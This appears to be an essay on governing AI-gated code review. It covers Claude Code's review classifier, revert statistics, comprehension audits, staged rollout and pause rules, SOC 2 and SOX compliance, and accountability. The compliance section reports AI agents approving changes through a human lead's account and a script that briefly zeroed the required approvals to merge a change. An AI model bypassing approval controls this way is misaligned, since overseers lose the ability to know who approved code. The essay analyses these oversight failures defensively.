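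In its own repository, Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a classifier to decide whether a change needs approval from two people, one or none, as Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without more reverts or incidents. The files that always need a person include those for billing, automatic updates and the build system, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *Claude Reviewing Claude*. The team also turns every past incident into a test for its AI reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer only if it improves the reviewer's score.

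Wang reports that merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40%. The lower revert rate is encouraging, but if merges had exactly doubled and the rate had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

paddo's main criticism is that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's own projects, a different company's model reviewed changes after Claude 51 times and found a serious bug in 29 of those reviews. These came from only about ten changes, some of which had been edited between the two reviews. Claude also judged which findings were real, so the figures are a reason to try a second model rather than an estimate of what it would catch.

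### Testing whether anyone understands the code

A team can lose its understanding of a system even when audits of individual changes find no problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the Claude Code codebase. Few people ever understood all of a large program, but somebody usually understood each part.

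Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose directly testing whether people understand the work they are responsible for. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, studies it and calls in the people responsible at short notice, so they have little time to cram. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they explain the design, how the code behaves and how it can fail, without help from AI. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone can answer each important question.

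The auditor then grades the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release software. One objection is that engineers will become scapegoats for code that management pressed them to produce. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the consequences fall on the organization and that results should stay out of performance reviews. That protection may be hard to maintain when one team's failure holds up a release.

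To show that reviewers' attention is declining, they measured human comments in public AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the original rate on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. These figures come from different calculations, but together they suggest that comments per contributor hardly changed (2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3, or about 1.1 for AI users). Reviewers seem to be spreading a similar amount of attention over far more code, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied.

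Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues designed them for companies developing the most advanced AI, where they think the cost is easiest to justify, but a smaller version would suit an ordinary software company. Once a quarter, someone from another team could ask the owners of the payment code what happens if the payment service charges a card but fails to confirm it. If none of them can answer, the gate shouldn't approve changes to that code.

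### Rolling out the gate and stopping it

A company can introduce a gate in four steps, with a decision at the end of each.

1. **Shadow mode.** While people still review everything, the company audits the gate's recorded decisions and measures how many planted faults the gate and the reviewers each stop. If the gate would approve serious faults that reviewers catch, it isn't ready.
2. **Visible labels.** The labels appear on pull requests, but a person still approves each one. Engineers report labels they think are wrong, and the company repeats the planted-fault test, because reviewers may read less carefully once they see a LOW label. It moves on only when it has corrected the errors and tested the gate again.
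3. **Limited enforcement.** The gate waives review for one kind of change that a revert can fully undo, as part of the randomized trial described earlier. The company continues only if the trial rules out an unacceptable rise in failures.
4. **Expansion.** The company adds one team, one kind of change or one step in the threshold at a time, and judges each by the failures among the newly admitted changes. If those are too high, it reverses that step and keeps the others.

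The backup company Rewind moved much faster. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes a week of shadow mode across more than 400 repositories. The gate had to match human decisions 90% of the time before going live. When people also reviewed changes it had approved, they agreed about 99% of the time, but a reviewer who approves everything would agree with all of the gate's approvals. There were also only about 40 pull requests a day, and the gate would approve around 40% of them, so a week yields about 100 approvals. Even if all of those were sound, the true rate of bad approvals could be nearly 4%.

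Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, explains how the software vendor Ona chose which changes to approve automatically. For two weeks, Ona tracked pull requests to which the human reviewer added nothing but approval, and then wrote rules to match them. This is a good way to find reviews that people have already stopped doing properly, but it doesn't show that the changes were safe.

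The company should write its rules for pausing the gate before the third step. Some events should pause it at once, such as an incident above a set cost or an agent altering the gate's settings. Others need a limit based on past failures. Suppose the gate approves 1,000 changes a month, and engineers normally revert four in every 1,000 such changes because of faults. Random variation will produce nine or more reverts in about one month in 50, so nine is a reasonable limit. If the true rate doubled, the limit would catch it only 41% of the time in the first month and 79% of the time within three months, so the company also needs audits to find what the limit misses.

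Any engineer on call should be able to pause the gate without asking permission. Restarting it should require approval from both the owner of the rules and someone who isn't responsible for delivery dates. A pause also requires enough reviewers to handle the extra changes. If the gate had been approving 600 of every 1,000 changes, pausing it raises the number people must review from 400 to 1,000, which encourages rubber-stamping. It's safer to slow the agents down until reviewers can keep up.

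Who owns the rules also matters between these emergencies. At Rewind, engineers can mark a type of AI comment as noise, and a person then decides whether to suppress it. Each suppression expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again, so one made during a few bad weeks can't permanently hide a real problem. A person always reviews changes to the gate's own rules.

### What auditors require

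Many software companies undergo a SOC 2 audit to show customers that they protect data. According to *Who Approved This?*, the relevant criterion, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorize, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but doesn't prescribe two-person review. Companies often choose such review as their evidence. If a company has told its auditor that a second person approves every change, it has to follow that rule or change the description before an automated gate starts approving changes.

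Companies have published little about what auditors have accepted. Stark writes that at Ona a person always merges, that this merge is the approval event for SOC 2, and that this keeps the company compliant. But the post appeared less than four weeks after the first automatic approval, so an audit probably hadn't tested the arrangement yet. North describes bringing in Rewind's compliance lead before launch, matching each control to evidence and assessing 13 ways the system could fail. This is sensible preparation, but North doesn't report an auditor's verdict either.

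*Who Approved This?* describes a startup where an auditor could miss weaknesses in human approval. After the company began enforcing its approval rule on 3 October, all 263 merges into its main branch by people or their agents had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, and the records can't show whether the lead made the decision. Days before 3 October, a script had set the required number of approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the rule ten seconds later. The study recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals and denying agents access to the settings that enforce the rule.

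Financial-reporting controls are stricter in practice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) makes the management of American public companies responsible for controls over financial reporting. The law doesn't mention pull requests, but auditors commonly test whether an independent person approved changes to systems that produce the accounts. Meta probably excludes human-written diffs to SOX code from its gate because it must be able to prove that the control worked, and a low risk score doesn't prove that anyone approved the change. DRS also predicts production incidents, and an error that records revenue in the wrong quarter may never cause one.

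### Who answers for code that nobody read

When the gate approves a change and a person merges it, that person's name is often the only one on the record. At Rewind, an agent can't merge its own pull request, and the person who merges it becomes the "accountable shipping engineer".

There are good arguments for this. People in charge of complex work regularly answer for details they haven't checked, as an editor does for a newspaper. The person who merges a change can refuse to, and usually knows why the company wanted it. Accountability can also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. At Ona, the engineers whose work Stark measured merged an average of 96 pull requests each in four weeks, about five per working day. Somebody who directed those changes could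 plausibly understand them all.

The argument against is that clicking to approve a change doesn't give anyone the knowledge needed to judge the code. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. They also discuss Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they couldn't understand or control. An engineer under pressure to merge dozens of agent-written changes a day is close to that position. The company can record who approved each change, but the next faulty one is just as likely to get through.

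It is fair to hold the person who merges a change responsible for that decision if they knew which checks were run and had the time and authority to refuse. They shouldn't be blamed for missing a fault that only a close reading would have revealed if company policy didn't require one. If the checkout change charges customers twice, the engineer should explain why they asked for retries without considering repeated payments. The owner of the rules should explain why the gate could approve payment code at all, and this second explanation is more likely to prevent the next failure.
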